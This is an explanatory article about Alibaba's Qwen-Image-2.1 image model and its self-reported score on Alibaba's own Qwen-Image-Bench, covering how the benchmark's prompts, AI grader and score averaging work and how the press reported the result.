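# Qwen-Image-2.1 on Qwen-Image-Bench: how Alibaba's image model scored against Nano Banana 2.0 and other models

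## The model, its rivals and what Alibaba reported

Qwen-Image-2.1, which the Chinese technology company Alibaba released around 20 September 2026, generates images from written descriptions and edits existing ones. Alibaba reported that the model scored 60.28 out of 100 on the Qwen-Image-Bench test, against 59.82 for the Google model that Alibaba labels Nano Banana 2.0.

Alibaba also built the test. Its Qwen team, which makes the company's AI models, described it in *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) in May, four months before the new model came out. The team also made the grader, Q-Judger, by further training its own Qwen3.6-27B model to mark the images. Anyone can download Q-Judger, so outsiders can in principle repeat the marking. At launch, though, there was no independent evaluation, and only Alibaba had reported the 0.46-point lead.

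### What a text-to-image model does, and why its output is hard to grade

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a prompt, the user's written description of what they want. Qwen's recent models do this with three networks. The first is a text encoder, a language model that turns the prompt into numbers. The second is a generator, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time, over about forty steps at the usual settings, with the encoded prompt guiding each step. The generator works on a compressed form of the image rather than on pixels, so a third network, a variational autoencoder (VAE), converts between the two. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 doubles compression* explains that the VAE compresses images into a much smaller form and rebuilds the full picture from it, which makes training faster and cheaper. The previous model, Qwen-Image-2.0, also came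 with a module that expands a short prompt into a long description, so the text used to generate a picture may be much more detailed than what the user typed.

Generated images are hard to grade because a prompt has no single right answer. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026), which reports tests that the company Everypixel ran with thirteen production professionals, lists the usual obvious failures: broken anatomy, gibberish where there should be text, and four objects where the prompt asked for five. These mistakes make weak models easy to rank. The best models make them less often, and then, Rebules writes, "people stop agreeing on which image is better". In Everypixel's tests, for example, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 ranked above real photographs overall but had no statistically clear advantage when testers compared the two directly.

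One way to avoid this problem is to replace the big question with many small ones. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), another benchmark for text-to-image models, breaks each prompt into a checklist of yes/no questions about the image. To choose an AI judge, its developers took 100 prompts from real user data, generated one image for each with SD3-Medium, and answered 1,810 questions by hand. The weaker AI judges were biased towards "yes". This bias is easy to miss because 1,268 of the 1,810 correct answers were "yes", so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 70% of the time.

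Checklists suit questions of fact, such as whether the dog is wearing a hat, but are less useful for judging whether a picture is good. Alibaba's test covers both. Its score has five top-level headings, or pillars. One is Alignment, which concerns whether the image matches the prompt. Two others, Aesthetics and Creative Generation, concern qualities that competent people judge differently.

### What Alibaba released

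Qwen-Image-2.1 both generates and edits images, tasks that earlier systems often split between two models. TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026) lists its main features: editing one part of a picture, combining up to ten reference images, producing images at 2K resolution (2048 by 2048 pixels for a square image), and creating transparent images. A transparent image file records how opaque each pixel is, so a designer can place a logo or cut-out figure over any background without trimming it first.

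The benchmark score covers almost none of this. Qwen-Image-Bench grades the pictures a model generates from prompts. It does not test editing a photograph, combining ten reference images or handling transparency, so the score of 60.28 does not show how well Qwen-Image-2.1 would retouch product shots.

Most coverage gave the model's size as 7B, meaning 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. According to TechNode, that is the size of the visual generation component. The text encoder is a separate, slightly larger model. *Qwen-Image-2.1*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed copies of open models, identifies the encoder as Qwen3-VL 8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. A working copy therefore has roughly 15 billion parameters, plus the VAE. The file sizes are consistent with this. Unsloth's 8-bit version, which stores each parameter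 in one byte, takes up 7.26 GB, which leaves no room for an encoder. For another compressed version, Unsloth's *Qwen-Image-2.1-GGUF* says that users must supply the encoder and the VAE themselves.

The parameter count given for the first Qwen-Image probably left out the encoder too. Willison (2025), in *Qwen-Image*, described it on its release day in August 2025 as a 20-billion-parameter model with a 53.97 GB download. At the usual two bytes each, 20 billion parameters need only about 40 GB. The generator has therefore shrunk from 20 billion parameters to 7 billion in about a year, though Qwen-Image-2.0 was already at 7 billion. The Decoder's *Qwen-Image-2.0 renders ancient Chinese calligraphy and PowerPoint slides with near-perfect text accuracy* mentions a model of similar size, LongCat-Image from the Chinese company Meituan, at 6 billion parameters, as well as Zhipu AI's GLM-Image, at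 16 billion.

The generator is small enough to run at home. Unsloth estimates that its heavily compressed version needs 11 GB of graphics memory and its 8-bit versions need 24 GB, though it says these are not tested minimums. On a 24 GB card, it suggests starting the 8-bit versions at 512 by 512 pixels, well below 2K. Compression also changes the images slightly. Unsloth's two 8-bit versions averaged 0.064 and 0.112 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference on which identical images score 0. A compressed copy may therefore not earn exactly the same benchmark score as the full model.

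Qwen-Image-2.1 has open weights, which means anyone can download its parameters. TechNode calls it open-source, which suggests more freedom than users get. *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1 claims to beat closed models* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that the model comes under a research licence, and that companies need a separate licence from Alibaba to use it commercially. This is more restrictive than Apache 2.0, the standard licence Alibaba used for the first Qwen-Image, which permits commercial use. The French site Developpez.com mentioned the change in the headline of *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images* and reported that some observers had remarked on it. Qwen kept the research licence for a later variant, Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo.

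The model is "open", but that does not make it free to use for a business choosing between it and a paid service from Google. The research licence is good enough for anyone who wants to check Alibaba's score, which is an improvement on Qwen-Image-2.0, whose weights Alibaba held back at launch.

### The rivals

Google makes two of the models in the comparison. Nano Banana 2.0 is Alibaba's label for the model that Google calls Nano Banana 2, which Everypixel's testers found best suited to trying many versions of an image quickly. Nano Banana Pro is a different model, also known as Gemini 3 Pro Image. VentureBeat's *Open source Qwen-Image-2512 launches to compete with Google's Nano Banana Pro* reports that it drew the strongest praise for its handling of text and layout in slides, posters and infographics. Alibaba's 0.46-point lead is over Nano Banana 2.0, not Nano Banana Pro, so "Nano Banana"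 alone in a headline is ambiguous.

The OpenAI rivals are GPT Image 1.5 and GPT Image 2. Everypixel's testers rated GPT Image 2 highly for precise commercial work, prompt following and photorealism, but found it slower. Neither was OpenAI's newest model by the time Alibaba published, so even a clear win over GPT Image 2 would have been over OpenAI's previous model. Sina's *GPT Image 2.5来了，OpenAI开始抄Banana的作业* (2026; "GPT Image 2.5 is here, and OpenAI has started copying Banana's homework") reported the overnight release of GPT Image 2.5 on 9 September, about eleven days before Qwen-Image-2.1. Its selling point was editing over several rounds, with the user marking changes directly on the picture, which the article says Nano Banana had offered a year earlier.

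Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, comes into the comparison through press coverage. Martindale (2026) named Meta beside OpenAI in the headline of *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, an article for the hardware site Tom's Hardware, but did not specify the Meta model there.

### From the announcement to the headlines

Alibaba described its aims fairly modestly. TechNode paraphrased Qwen as saying it designed the model to balance image quality, inference efficiency (how much computing each picture takes) and cost. A model can do that without producing the best pictures. The claim that it beat Google comes from its Qwen-Image-Bench score.

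Some press coverage left out the score. TechNode's report of 21 September mentions no benchmark. A day later, *Qwen-Image-2.1* (2026), a post on the German technology news site heise online, led with transparency, then covered local image editing and reference images. This was a reasonable approach, since the benchmark covers so little of the release.

Other outlets led with the comparison to rival models. On 20 September gen-ai.news, summarising an article from The Decoder, said in its headline that the model "claims to beat closed models", meaning models whose weights are not public. The text says it "reportedly matches or surpasses" several of them on "standard image generation benchmarks". "Standard" is the wrong word for the benchmark behind the 60.28 figure, because Qwen-Image-Bench was four months old and came from Alibaba, whose model had just won on it.

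The summary of Martindale's 23 September Tom's Hardware article correctly says that the developers claim a win over Nano Banana 2.0 on "internal benchmarks". The looser headline says that Alibaba "claims" to beat Google and that "benchmarks show" the model is "competitive with OpenAI and Meta image models". The change from "claims" to "show" makes the second statement sound better established, although nobody outside Alibaba had yet confirmed either. "Competitive" could also mean slightly ahead, level or some way behind, so readers can't tell which of these Alibaba's numbers support.

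Alibaba also runs AI Arena, a site that ranked one of its earlier models, Qwen-Image-2512. When that model was released, VentureBeat reported that it ranked as the strongest open-source image model on the site, where people vote on images without knowing which model made them. The score of 60.28 came from a model that Alibaba trained, not from human votes.

Everypixel's comparison, which Rebules wrote up on 25 September, was the closest thing to an outside check in the days after the release. But the Qwen model its thirteen professionals tested was Qwen Image 2, the predecessor.

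## What the benchmark asks a model to draw

### Why Alibaba built another test

Developers have often compared text-to-image models on two older tests, GenEval and DPG-Bench. GenEval, from 2023, uses short prompts about everyday objects. *Normalizing Trajectory Models* (2026) lists its six tasks: drawing one object, drawing two objects, drawing the right number, getting a colour right, placing one object to the left of or above another, and giving each of several objects its own colour. An object detector checks the picture. DPG-Bench uses 1,065 much longer prompts, and a model that answers questions about images checks each detail.

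Leading models now do so well on these tests that the scores barely separate them. According to *GenOlympiad* (2026), models have reached 90% on GenEval. On DPG-Bench, *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) lists 88.32 for the first Qwen-Image, 88.14 for another open model, Z-Image, and 85.98 for GPT Image 2. GPT Image 2 comes last of the three, by less than 2.4 points, although it took first place on Qwen-Image-Bench, where the first Qwen-Image finished sixteenth out of eighteen. *Boogu-Image-0.1* describes a "significant gap" between both older tests and what people prefer, and includes its own results on them only for reference.

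Qwen-Image-2512 is newer than the original Qwen-Image and did well with voters on AI Arena, but its GenEval score in *LLaDA-Image* (2026) is lower, at 0.75 against 0.87. Most of the drop is in two of the six tasks. One of them is counting, where it scored 0.57 against the original's 0.89.

Some of this may be due to errors by the checker. For *EPIC* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that GenEval had failed and judged that 190 of them (84%) did what the prompt asked. That is a large share, though the reviewer was also an AI and the images came from a single system. *DynEval* (2026) also criticises GenEval's dependence on a detector. Training can distort the scores too. *i1* (2026) warns that many developers fine-tune on the BLIP3o-60K dataset, which raises GenEval scores but not scores on other tests.

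So Alibaba's case for a new test has support beyond its own claims. *Qwen-Image-Bench* makes the same criticism of bunched scores and calls the growing mismatch with human judgement "benchmark drift". It also says that older tests rarely check whether a picture gets physics, culture or facts right, and that they have no good way of grading creative work. Many of their prompts are also very short. Prompts in T2I-CompBench, a well-known test, average 12.65 tokens (words or pieces of words), while a professional's brief would usually be much longer.

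### Five pillars, 23 sub-capabilities, 56 facets

Alibaba worked with professional artists to divide image-making into three levels. The five pillars are the top level. Each pillar is divided into sub-capabilities, and each sub-capability into one or more facets, which are the individual grading criteria. For example, the pillar Creative Generation contains the sub-capability Text Rendering, which contains the facet Text Accuracy. Each facet has a question about the picture, which for Text Accuracy is whether any text is legible and free of garbled characters and misspellings.

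| Pillar | What it covers | Sub-capabilities | Facets | Examples of facets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Whether the picture is technically sound and looks real | 3 | 6 | Physical Logic, Edge Clarity, Naturalness |
| Aesthetics | Whether it looks good and has the right mood and style | 6 | 6 | Color Harmony, Style Control, Anatomical Fidelity |
| Alignment | Whether it matches the prompt | 5 | 16 | Quantity, 2D Space, Contact Interaction |
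| Real-world Fidelity | Whether it gets real things right, and is fair and safe | 3 | 8 | Animals, Cultural Elements, Social Bias |
| Creative Generation | Whether it would serve as design, film, comic or other creative work | 6 | 20 | Text Accuracy, Game Design, Storyboard Creation |

The names don't always show what they cover. Human anatomy comes under Aesthetics, while animal anatomy comes under Real-world Fidelity. Two facets are called Composition. The one in Aesthetics covers whether the picture is balanced and pleasing, and the one in Creative Generation covers whether it follows a rule set in the prompt, such as the rule of thirds.

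"Creative Generation" is the most misleading pillar name, because only one of its 20 facets, Imagination, is about originality. Most of the others test whether a model can follow an instruction or do competent professional work, such as using the requested font, translating a phrase correctly, drawing the right number of panels, shooting from a low angle or making game icons recognisable. These skills are useful to measure because clients pay for them, but a model with few original ideas could score very well on this pillar by following detailed briefs accurately.

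### How Alibaba made the prompts

Alibaba produced the prompts in four steps.

1. **Choosing facets.** For each prompt, the team picked at least three facets to test, from at least three pillars where possible. It balanced the choices so that each facet and each pillar would come up about equally often.
2. **Drafting.** Two language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.2, wrote matching drafts in Chinese and English. They also wrote notes on how the draft tested each chosen facet, so that nobody had to guess the connection afterwards.
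3. **Review.** Professional artists threw out prompts that were trivial, ambiguous or too easy to tell models apart. They rewrote drafts that tested a facet only weakly, and checked the facets again.
4. **Lengthening.** A language model expanded prompts into long versions, adding detail about the scene while keeping the meaning. The dividing line between short and long was 70 characters in Chinese and 235 in English. The team then matched the longer text to the facets again, adding up to five.

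The benchmark has 1,000 prompts, 500 short and 500 long, each in two languages. They cover 17 application domains, and *GenOlympiad* says they reflect real demand from designers in fields such as games, products and fashion.

Language models wrote the first drafts of the prompts, and artists reviewed them. A language model then wrote the long versions, which make up half of the prompts, and the paper doesn't mention any artist checking the detail it added.

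Because the benchmark uses the same 1,000 prompts in Chinese and English, any difference between a model's scores in the two languages is likely due to the language. The drawback is that Chinese and English speakers don't ask for the same pictures in the same way. For this reason, *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a rival test from the Chinese company Tencent, uses Chinese and English prompts that were collected separately. Portraits make up 19.7% of its general Chinese prompts, while no type of scene exceeds 11% of the English ones.

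### What the prompts look like

*Beyond Basic Generation*, a post from Alibaba's AI laboratory, Tongyi Lab, includes six of the prompts. One is for a pixel-art screenshot of a town in a 2D role-playing game, with a fountain, a weapon shop, an inn and three characters. The upper left corner must have a simple display that reads "HP 100/100" and "Gold 250" in clear text.

The prompt tests seven facets from four pillars: Game Design, Art Design and Text Accuracy from Creative Generation; 2D Space and Composition Relationship from Alignment; Style Control from Aesthetics; and Resolution from Quality. A picture can succeed on some and fail on others. For instance, it could show a charming town but have "HP 100/10O" in the corner, with a letter O in place of the last zero.

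This example also shows that the facets can fit a prompt awkwardly. The grader judges Resolution by whether the picture is high-definition and "free from visible pixelation", but this prompt is for pixel art, so the grader has to recognize that the pixels are deliberate. Tongyi Lab also doesn't list Quantity among the prompt's facets, even though the prompt specifies exactly three characters, so the list doesn't cover everything the user requested.

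Another prompt describes a candid photograph backstage at a fashion show at Central Saint Martins, the London art school. A stylist tightens a model's corset and pins on a cape in front of a lit mirror. The hands must be accurate, the fabric must pull realistically against the pins, and the reflection must make sense and form a second image within the picture. The facets are Fashion Styling, Contact Interaction, Art Design, Camera/Lens Style, Composition and Physical Logic.

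This prompt is much harder than GenEval's "two objects" task. A model could draw a stylist, a corset and a mirror and still get the picture wrong, because the hard part is how they touch and reflect each other.

The other examples are an Impressionist café in the style of Monet, sad street performers in the style of Picasso's Blue Period, an American superhero comic, and a range of stationery based on the Dunhuang murals in China. Of the six prompts, only the stationery one lists a facet from Real-world Fidelity (Cultural Elements). The Picasso prompt lists nothing from Creative Generation, though a designer might call it creative.

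### Which facets tell models apart

A facet helps rank models only if they score differently on it. The paper measures this by comparing the variance of 18 models' scores on each facet. The variance on Creative Generation is over 11 times that on Quality and over four times that on Aesthetics. Variance is based on squared distances from the average score, so 11 times the variance means a spread about 3.3 times as wide. The gap between the best and worst models differs by a similar factor, at 30.6 points for Creative Generation and 10.2 for Quality on Chinese prompts.

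Text Accuracy separates models more than any other facet. On Chinese prompts, scores range from under 16 to over 80. Information Visualization (turning an abstract or scientific idea into a clear picture) comes second, and Cross-lingual Generation (translating text correctly within the image) comes third. Tongyi Lab reports that these three facets, along with Storyboard Creation, Comic Creation, Graphic Design and Game Design, show the largest gaps in both languages. Six of the seven belong to Creative Generation.

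A model can therefore gain much more by improving its lettering and layout than by making its edges a little sharper. Liang and colleagues still rate Qwen-Image-Bench's coverage of text rendering as only "Partial", though they are promoting their own test, in which half of the 4,000 prompts are about text.

The paper also claims that, of the five pillars, scores vary most on its two new ones, Creative Generation and Real-world Fidelity. Its scores on Chinese prompts support this for Creative Generation but not for Real-world Fidelity. The gap between the best and worst model is 14.2 points on Real-world Fidelity, which is less than on Alignment (18.0) or Aesthetics (17.4). Variances calculated from the same scores are about 76 for Creative Generation, 23 for Alignment, 18 for Aesthetics, 17 for Real-world Fidelity and 7 for Quality. On English prompts, Alignment, Aesthetics and Real-world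 Fidelity are roughly level, between the other two pillars.

Real-world Fidelity scores probably differ so little between models because of Fairness and Safety & Compliance, two of its three sub-capabilities. Nearly every model scores close to 60 on both, which is the score for a plain pass. The third sub-capability, World Knowledge, has a 32-point gap between the best and worst models, but averaging it with the other two hides most of that difference.

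The paper attributes the uniform 60s to safety training across the industry. That may be part of the reason, but the prompts are also mostly harmless. None of the six published examples lists a facet from Fairness or Safety & Compliance, and a request for a Monet café is unlikely to produce hate symbols. It's also hard to see how a picture of a café could be safe enough to earn more than a pass. A score of 60 here shows that a model produces unobjectionable images for ordinary design work, but not how it responds to attempts at misuse.

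### Where every model does badly

On five facets, all 18 models did poorly. The table gives the best score that any of them achieved.

| Facet | What the grader checks | Best score, Chinese prompts | Best score, English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical Fidelity | Human faces, bodies and skin | 20.91 | 23.46 |
| Physical Logic | Gravity, reflections, shadows, stability | 31.92 | 30.86 |
| Objects | Structure and distinctive features of real items | 41.93 | 48.72 |
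| Animals | Anatomy and biological detail of real animals | 42.64 | 51.40 |
| Contact Interaction | Whether people or things touch realistically | 43.32 | 42.51 |

On Chinese prompts, even the strongest model scores below 44 on all five facets. The paper states this as a general conclusion, but on English prompts the best scores for Objects and Animals are above 44.

The best score on Anatomical Fidelity was 20.91. A pass is worth 60 points and a fail nothing, so even the leading model failed on at least 65% of the images graded on this measure.

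*Qwen-Image-Bench* explains the pattern by saying that models reproduce how things look better than they understand how things work. Models have learned what fur, skin and film grain look like, and they do well on facets such as Art Design and Camera/Lens Style. They do badly when a picture depends on things like how a skeleton fits together or where an object's weight rests. The pins, hands and mirror in the backstage prompt test this kind of understanding.

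The explanation fits Physical Logic and Contact Interaction well. It's less convincing for Anatomical Fidelity, which requires realistic pores and fine lines on facial skin as well as correct faces, skeletons and limbs. A portrait with perfect proportions but airbrushed skin could fail because of its surface texture, which models are supposed to be good at. Without separate grades for bodies and skin, nobody can tell how much each contributes to the low score.

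The paper predicts that small improvements to current methods probably won't solve these problems. Its scores predate Qwen-Image-2.1 and GPT Image 2.5, so they can't show whether the prediction was right.

### What the test leaves out

None of the facets on the *Qwen-Image-Bench* model card covers editing. The benchmark paper lists interactive editing and video as future extensions. In its *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba assessed an earlier model's image generation with Qwen-Image-Bench and its editing with votes in an arena.

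Speed and cost don't count either. The same picture gets the same score however long it takes to generate and whatever it costs. The 60.28 therefore doesn't reflect how well Qwen-Image-2.1 meets two of Qwen's three stated aims for it, efficiency and cost.

The test also has no facet for consistency across several images, such as keeping the same girl on every page of a children's book or the same bottle in every shot of an advertising campaign. The grader scores one picture at a time. Storyboard Creation covers whether a single picture has the requested panel layout, and Comic Creation covers whether it has the requested comic style. A four-panel strip could satisfy both even if the hero's face changed from one panel to the next.

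## How an image becomes a score

In Qwen-Image-Bench, Q-Judger grades each of a model's pictures on a list of facets, and a fixed scale converts the grades into points. Three rounds of averaging turn those points into a score for the picture. The model's overall score, such as the 60.28 that Alibaba reported, is the average of its picture scores.

### What the grader receives

The *Qwen-Image-Bench* paper prints the full request sent to Q-Judger. Each request contains the prompt, the picture, the name of one pillar, the grading rules and that pillar's checklist of questions, but not the name of the model that made the picture. Grading one picture on all five pillars takes five requests, so grading a model on all 1,000 prompts in one language takes 5,000.

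Q-Judger writes out its reasoning, then gives each facet one of four grades:

- **0 (fail):** the picture has a clear defect that noticeably lowers its quality.
- **1 (pass):** the picture has no defect and meets basic expectations.
- **2 (excel):** the picture is exceptionally good in some concrete way.
- **N/A:** the question doesn't apply to this picture or prompt.

Q-Judger has no grade for a small flaw. A slightly crooked letter is more than "no defect" but may be less than a "clear defect", so Q-Judger must either pass or fail it. Two nearly identical pictures can therefore get very different results on a facet.

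The final answer is a machine-readable list of grades. In the sample on the *Qwen-Image-Bench* model card, a picture excels on Material Texture and Resolution and passes the other four Quality facets.

### How Alibaba trained the grader

Alibaba made Q-Judger by fine-tuning Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model that handles text and images, on more than 130,000 prompt-image pairs. Eighty art-academy graduates with backgrounds in photography, directing or fine arts graded the pairs. Alibaba assigned each pair at random to at least three graders and hid which model had made the image.

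The graders saw the facets assigned to each prompt, with a question for each, and graded the picture on each facet separately. *Qwen-Image-Bench* argues that a single mark lets obvious qualities, such as beauty, outweigh subtler ones, such as whether a historical costume is right. The team also balanced the training pairs by source model, difficulty and facet, so that Q-Judger would train on plenty of examples of each.

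Alibaba used human graders partly to avoid passing on another AI model's biases. UniGenBench++, for example, trained its grader on the judgements of Google's Gemini 2.5, so that grader may have picked up Gemini's biases. Q-Judger learned from human grades instead, although it still started out as a Qwen model.

It's less clear how independent the three grades for each pair were, because the paper calls them independent but also says the graders reviewed one another's judgements. A review catches careless mistakes, but it can also push graders towards the same answer when they really disagree. The team doesn't report how often the graders agreed before the review, or how it combined their grades into one training label. These gaps hardly matter for Quantity, where graders only have to count, but they matter more for Emotional Expression, where three artists could reasonably give three different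 answers.

### The fixed settings

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so it could pass a picture on one run and fail it on the next. Alibaba fixed Q-Judger's settings to prevent this. The *Qwen-Image-Bench* model card lists them:

| Setting | Value | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 | Makes the model choose the most likely next token |
| Top-k | 1 | Limits the choice to the single most likely token |
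| Top-p | 1.0 | Adds no further limit |
| Seed | 42 | Fixes any random choices, though the settings above leave none |
| Repetition penalty | 1.05 | Slightly discourages repetition |
| Thinking mode | On | Makes the model reason before it gives grades |
| Maximum new tokens | 4,096 | Limits the length of each response |
| Maximum batch size | 24 | Limits how many requests run together |

With these settings, the same picture should get the same grades each time, at least on the same software and hardware. Q-Judger can run on ms-swift, the original program, or vLLM, which is faster and the default, according to the README in a copy of the *Qwen-Image-Bench* code kept by the image-model company Stability AI. Different programs can round numbers slightly differently, which can change a grade when two tokens are almost equally likely. A comparison between two models is therefore more reliable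 if the same program is used to grade both.

The settings make the grading repeatable, but a second picture generated from the same prompt starts from different random noise, so it could get different grades.

Outsiders can also check the arithmetic without running Q-Judger, because Alibaba released Q-Judger's answers for the original leaderboard and a script that recalculates the scores from them. The README's example file has "0518" in its name, which suggests a date of 18 May. If so, the file is too old to include Qwen-Image-2.1, and checking its score of 60.28 would require that model's pictures or Q-Judger's answers about them.

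### Why a pass is worth 60

A fail earns 0 points, a pass 60 and an excel 100. If the grades were evenly spaced, a pass would be worth 50.

*Qwen-Image-Bench* gives two reasons for scoring a pass as 60. It is a conventional pass mark on a 100-point scale. The team also thinks users care much more about the difference between unacceptable and acceptable than about the difference between acceptable and excellent, so the step from fail to pass is worth 60 points and the step from pass to excel is worth 40.

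Scoring a pass at 60 instead of 50 rewards consistency. Suppose one model passes every facet, while another fails half of them and excels on the rest. The first averages 60 and the second 50, whereas both would average 50 if a pass were worth 50. A model that fails two facets needs to excel on three others to bring its average back to 60.

The team's reasoning is sensible, but it doesn't establish that a pass should be worth exactly 60. A publisher who rejects any cover with a misspelt title might want a fail to lower the score more. The paper doesn't report how the rankings would change if a pass were worth 50 or 70.

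### From facets to an overall score

Each step is a plain average:

1. **Sub-capability score** = total points of its graded facets ÷ number of those facets
2. **Pillar score** = total of its sub-capability scores ÷ number of sub-capabilities with a score
3. **Image score** = total of its pillar scores ÷ number of pillars with a score
4. **Overall score** = total of the image scores ÷ number of images

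The benchmark excludes facets marked N/A from the score instead of counting them as zero. It also excludes any sub-capability or pillar with no graded facets.

Averaging in steps keeps pillars with more facets from dominating the score. Creative Generation has 20 facets and Quality has six, so if every facet counted equally, Creative Generation could have more than three times the influence of Quality. Alibaba's method gives equal weight to every pillar that has a score for a picture. The drawback is that facets count unequally, sometimes in odd ways.

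### A worked example

The pixel-art game town from Tongyi Lab makes a good example because it has seven assigned facets in four pillars. The grades below are invented for a picture with a convincing game design and an excellent pixel-art style, but garbled text in the corner where the player's health and gold should be.

| Facet | Pillar | Sub-capability | Points | Share of the image score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
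| Game Design | Creative Generation | Design Applications | 100 | 6.25% |
| Art Design | Creative Generation | Design Applications | 60 | 6.25% |
| Text Accuracy | Creative Generation | Text Rendering | 0 | 12.5% |
| 2D Space | Alignment | Layout | 60 | 12.5% |
| Composition Relationship | Alignment | Relations | 60 | 12.5% |
| Resolution | Quality | Resolution | 60 | 25% |
| Style Control | Aesthetics | Style Control | 100 | 25% |

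Game Design and Art Design average 80, so Design Applications scores 80. Text Accuracy is the only graded facet in Text Rendering and scores 0, so Text Rendering also scores 0. Creative Generation is the average of 80 and 0, which is 40. Alignment and Quality each score 60, and Aesthetics scores 100. Real-world Fidelity has no assigned facets here, so it is left out of the average. The image score is (40 + 60 + 60 + 100) ÷ 4 = 65.

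If the text were legible and correct and everything else stayed the same, Text Rendering would rise from 0 to 60, Creative Generation from 40 to 70, and the image score from 65 to 72.5.

A facet's weight depends on how many others share its branch. Resolution is the only Quality facet for this prompt, so it accounts for a quarter of the score. Game Design shares its sub-capability with Art Design and its pillar with Text Accuracy, so it accounts for only a sixteenth. Resolution therefore counts four times as much as Game Design, even though the prompt is for a game screenshot. If the picture excelled on Resolution instead of just passing, it would gain 10 points, compared with 7.5 for fixing the text.

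Facets also have unequal weight within the full checklists. Imagination is the only facet in its sub-capability, while Visual Storytelling has seven. If all of them applied to a picture, Imagination would count seven times as much as each storytelling facet, such as Storyboard Creation.

The screenshot with the garbled text scores 65, which is more than the 60 a picture with no defects would get for passing all seven facets. That doesn't fit well with the team's view that acceptable work matters more than excellent work. The failed text lowers the score by 7.5 points compared with a pass, but the two excellent grades add 12.5, of which 10 come from Style Control. Style Control's large share of the score widens the lead, but the picture would still average about 63 if all seven facets counted equally.

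### Which facets enter the average

The example assumes that only the facets assigned to the prompt count. The *Qwen-Image-Bench* paper can also be read as counting every facet that Q-Judger marks as applicable.

The paper describes in two ways which facets Q-Judger grades. Its equations average over the facets that a prompt "activates", and its summary of the algorithm has Q-Judger grade only those, which suggests that facets are assigned to each prompt before grading. Elsewhere, the paper describes Q-Judger as grading all 56 facets and excluding any that don't apply, such as Fashion Styling for a landscape. The method in the *Qwen-Image-Bench* model card is closer to the second description, since it averages every grade that isn't N/A.

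The choice affects which mistakes lose points. For example, the game town's assigned facets leave out Quantity, so a picture with five characters instead of three loses points under Quantity only if every applicable facet counts.

The released code suggests that facets are assigned to each prompt in advance, though the *Qwen-Image-Bench* README doesn't state the rule. The README lists a file that links each prompt's ID number to its dimensions, for use when Q-Judger grades pictures. Users must supply that ID along with the prompt's text. The ID would be unnecessary if Q-Judger chose the facets from the prompt and picture alone.

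Some pictures must be missing a score on at least one pillar. If every picture had all five scores, a model's overall score would equal the average of its five pillar scores. On Chinese prompts, however, GLM Image's published pillar scores average 47.54, while its overall score is 48.19.

The missing scores are probably mostly in Real-world Fidelity and Creative Generation. Weighting those two pillars at an eighth each and the other three at a quarter each reproduces the overall scores of all 18 models on Chinese prompts to within 0.2 points, while equal weights are off by as much as 0.94. Other weights may fit too, because models that do well on one pillar tend to do well on the rest. But the six prompts that Tongyi Lab published show a similar pattern. All six have assigned facets from Quality and Alignment, four have some from Creative Generation, and only one has any from Real-world Fidelity.

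This also supports the reading that the average covers only assigned facets. Real-world Fidelity includes a question about whether the picture is safe, which could apply to any picture. If every applicable facet counted, that pillar should almost never be missing, unless Q-Judger often marks the safety question N/A for harmless pictures. The reading is most likely correct, though the evidence is indirect.

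If the estimated weights are roughly right, the two pillars that Alibaba presents as the benchmark's main advance each count about half as much as Quality, Aesthetics or Alignment. That would be strange, since the team says it tried to make each pillar come up about equally often.

It also means that an overall score calculated from the five pillar scores in a results table can be wrong. For Nano Banana 2.0, that method gives 59.92 instead of the published 59.82.

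People who use Q-Judger through other software may also get scores that differ from Alibaba's. DiffSynth-Studio's *Image Quality Evaluation Metrics*, the guide to a toolkit for running and training image models, describes a version that takes only a prompt and a picture. Without a prompt ID or a list of assigned facets, it presumably averages the scores for whichever facets Q-Judger marks as applicable. This is convenient for grading pictures from new prompts.

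The game town shows how large the difference could be. Suppose Q-Judger also gives the version with garbled text a pass, worth 60, on Text Layout and on Safety & Compliance, neither of which is assigned to the prompt. Text Rendering becomes the average of 0 and 60, or 30, which raises Creative Generation from 40 to 55. Real-world Fidelity is added to the average at 60. The image score is then (55 + 60 + 60 + 100 + 60) ÷ 5 = 67, two points higher than before, though the picture and the grades on the original seven facets are the same. The grade for the garbled text now makes up only 5% of the score, down from 12.5%.

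### What a score near 60 means

Because a pass is worth 60 points, it's tempting to read 60.28 as "slightly better than a pass on everything". That would be one way to get the score, but very different sets of grades can produce the same average:

| Fails | Passes | Excels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 60 |
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 60 |
| 40% | 0% | 60% | 60 |

A model with the first set of grades would be dependable but a bit dull, while every picture from a model with the last set would be either excellent or badly flawed, so users would have to check each one.

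A model's images receive a mix of grades, and the mix varies a lot between facets. *Qwen-Image-Bench* reports that GPT Image 2 scored 91.8 on Game Design with Chinese prompts, so it must have excelled on at least 79% of the images graded on that facet. On Physical Logic, one of the facets where every model does badly, it must have failed on at least 46%.

An average below 60 must include some fails, because passes alone would bring it to 60. Nano Banana 2.0's Quality score of 54.77 therefore includes fails, even though Quality covers basics such as sharp edges and realistic materials. An average above 60 must include some excels, but it may also include fails, so Qwen-Image-2.1's 60.28 alone doesn't show how often the model makes mistakes or which kinds. A designer who needs reliable lettering would learn more from its Text Accuracy score.

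The score also isn't a percentage, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that 60% of the pictures were usable or that the model is 60% as good as a professional artist. The team compared 18 image models and didn't include pictures by human artists, so it's unknown what a professional would score.

A Qwen-Image-Bench score also can't be compared with scores from other tests. DiffSynth-Studio advises comparing scores only within the same metric. The first Qwen-Image, for example, scored 88.32 on DPG-Bench but 49.23 on Qwen-Image-Bench with Chinese prompts.

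## The scores, model by model

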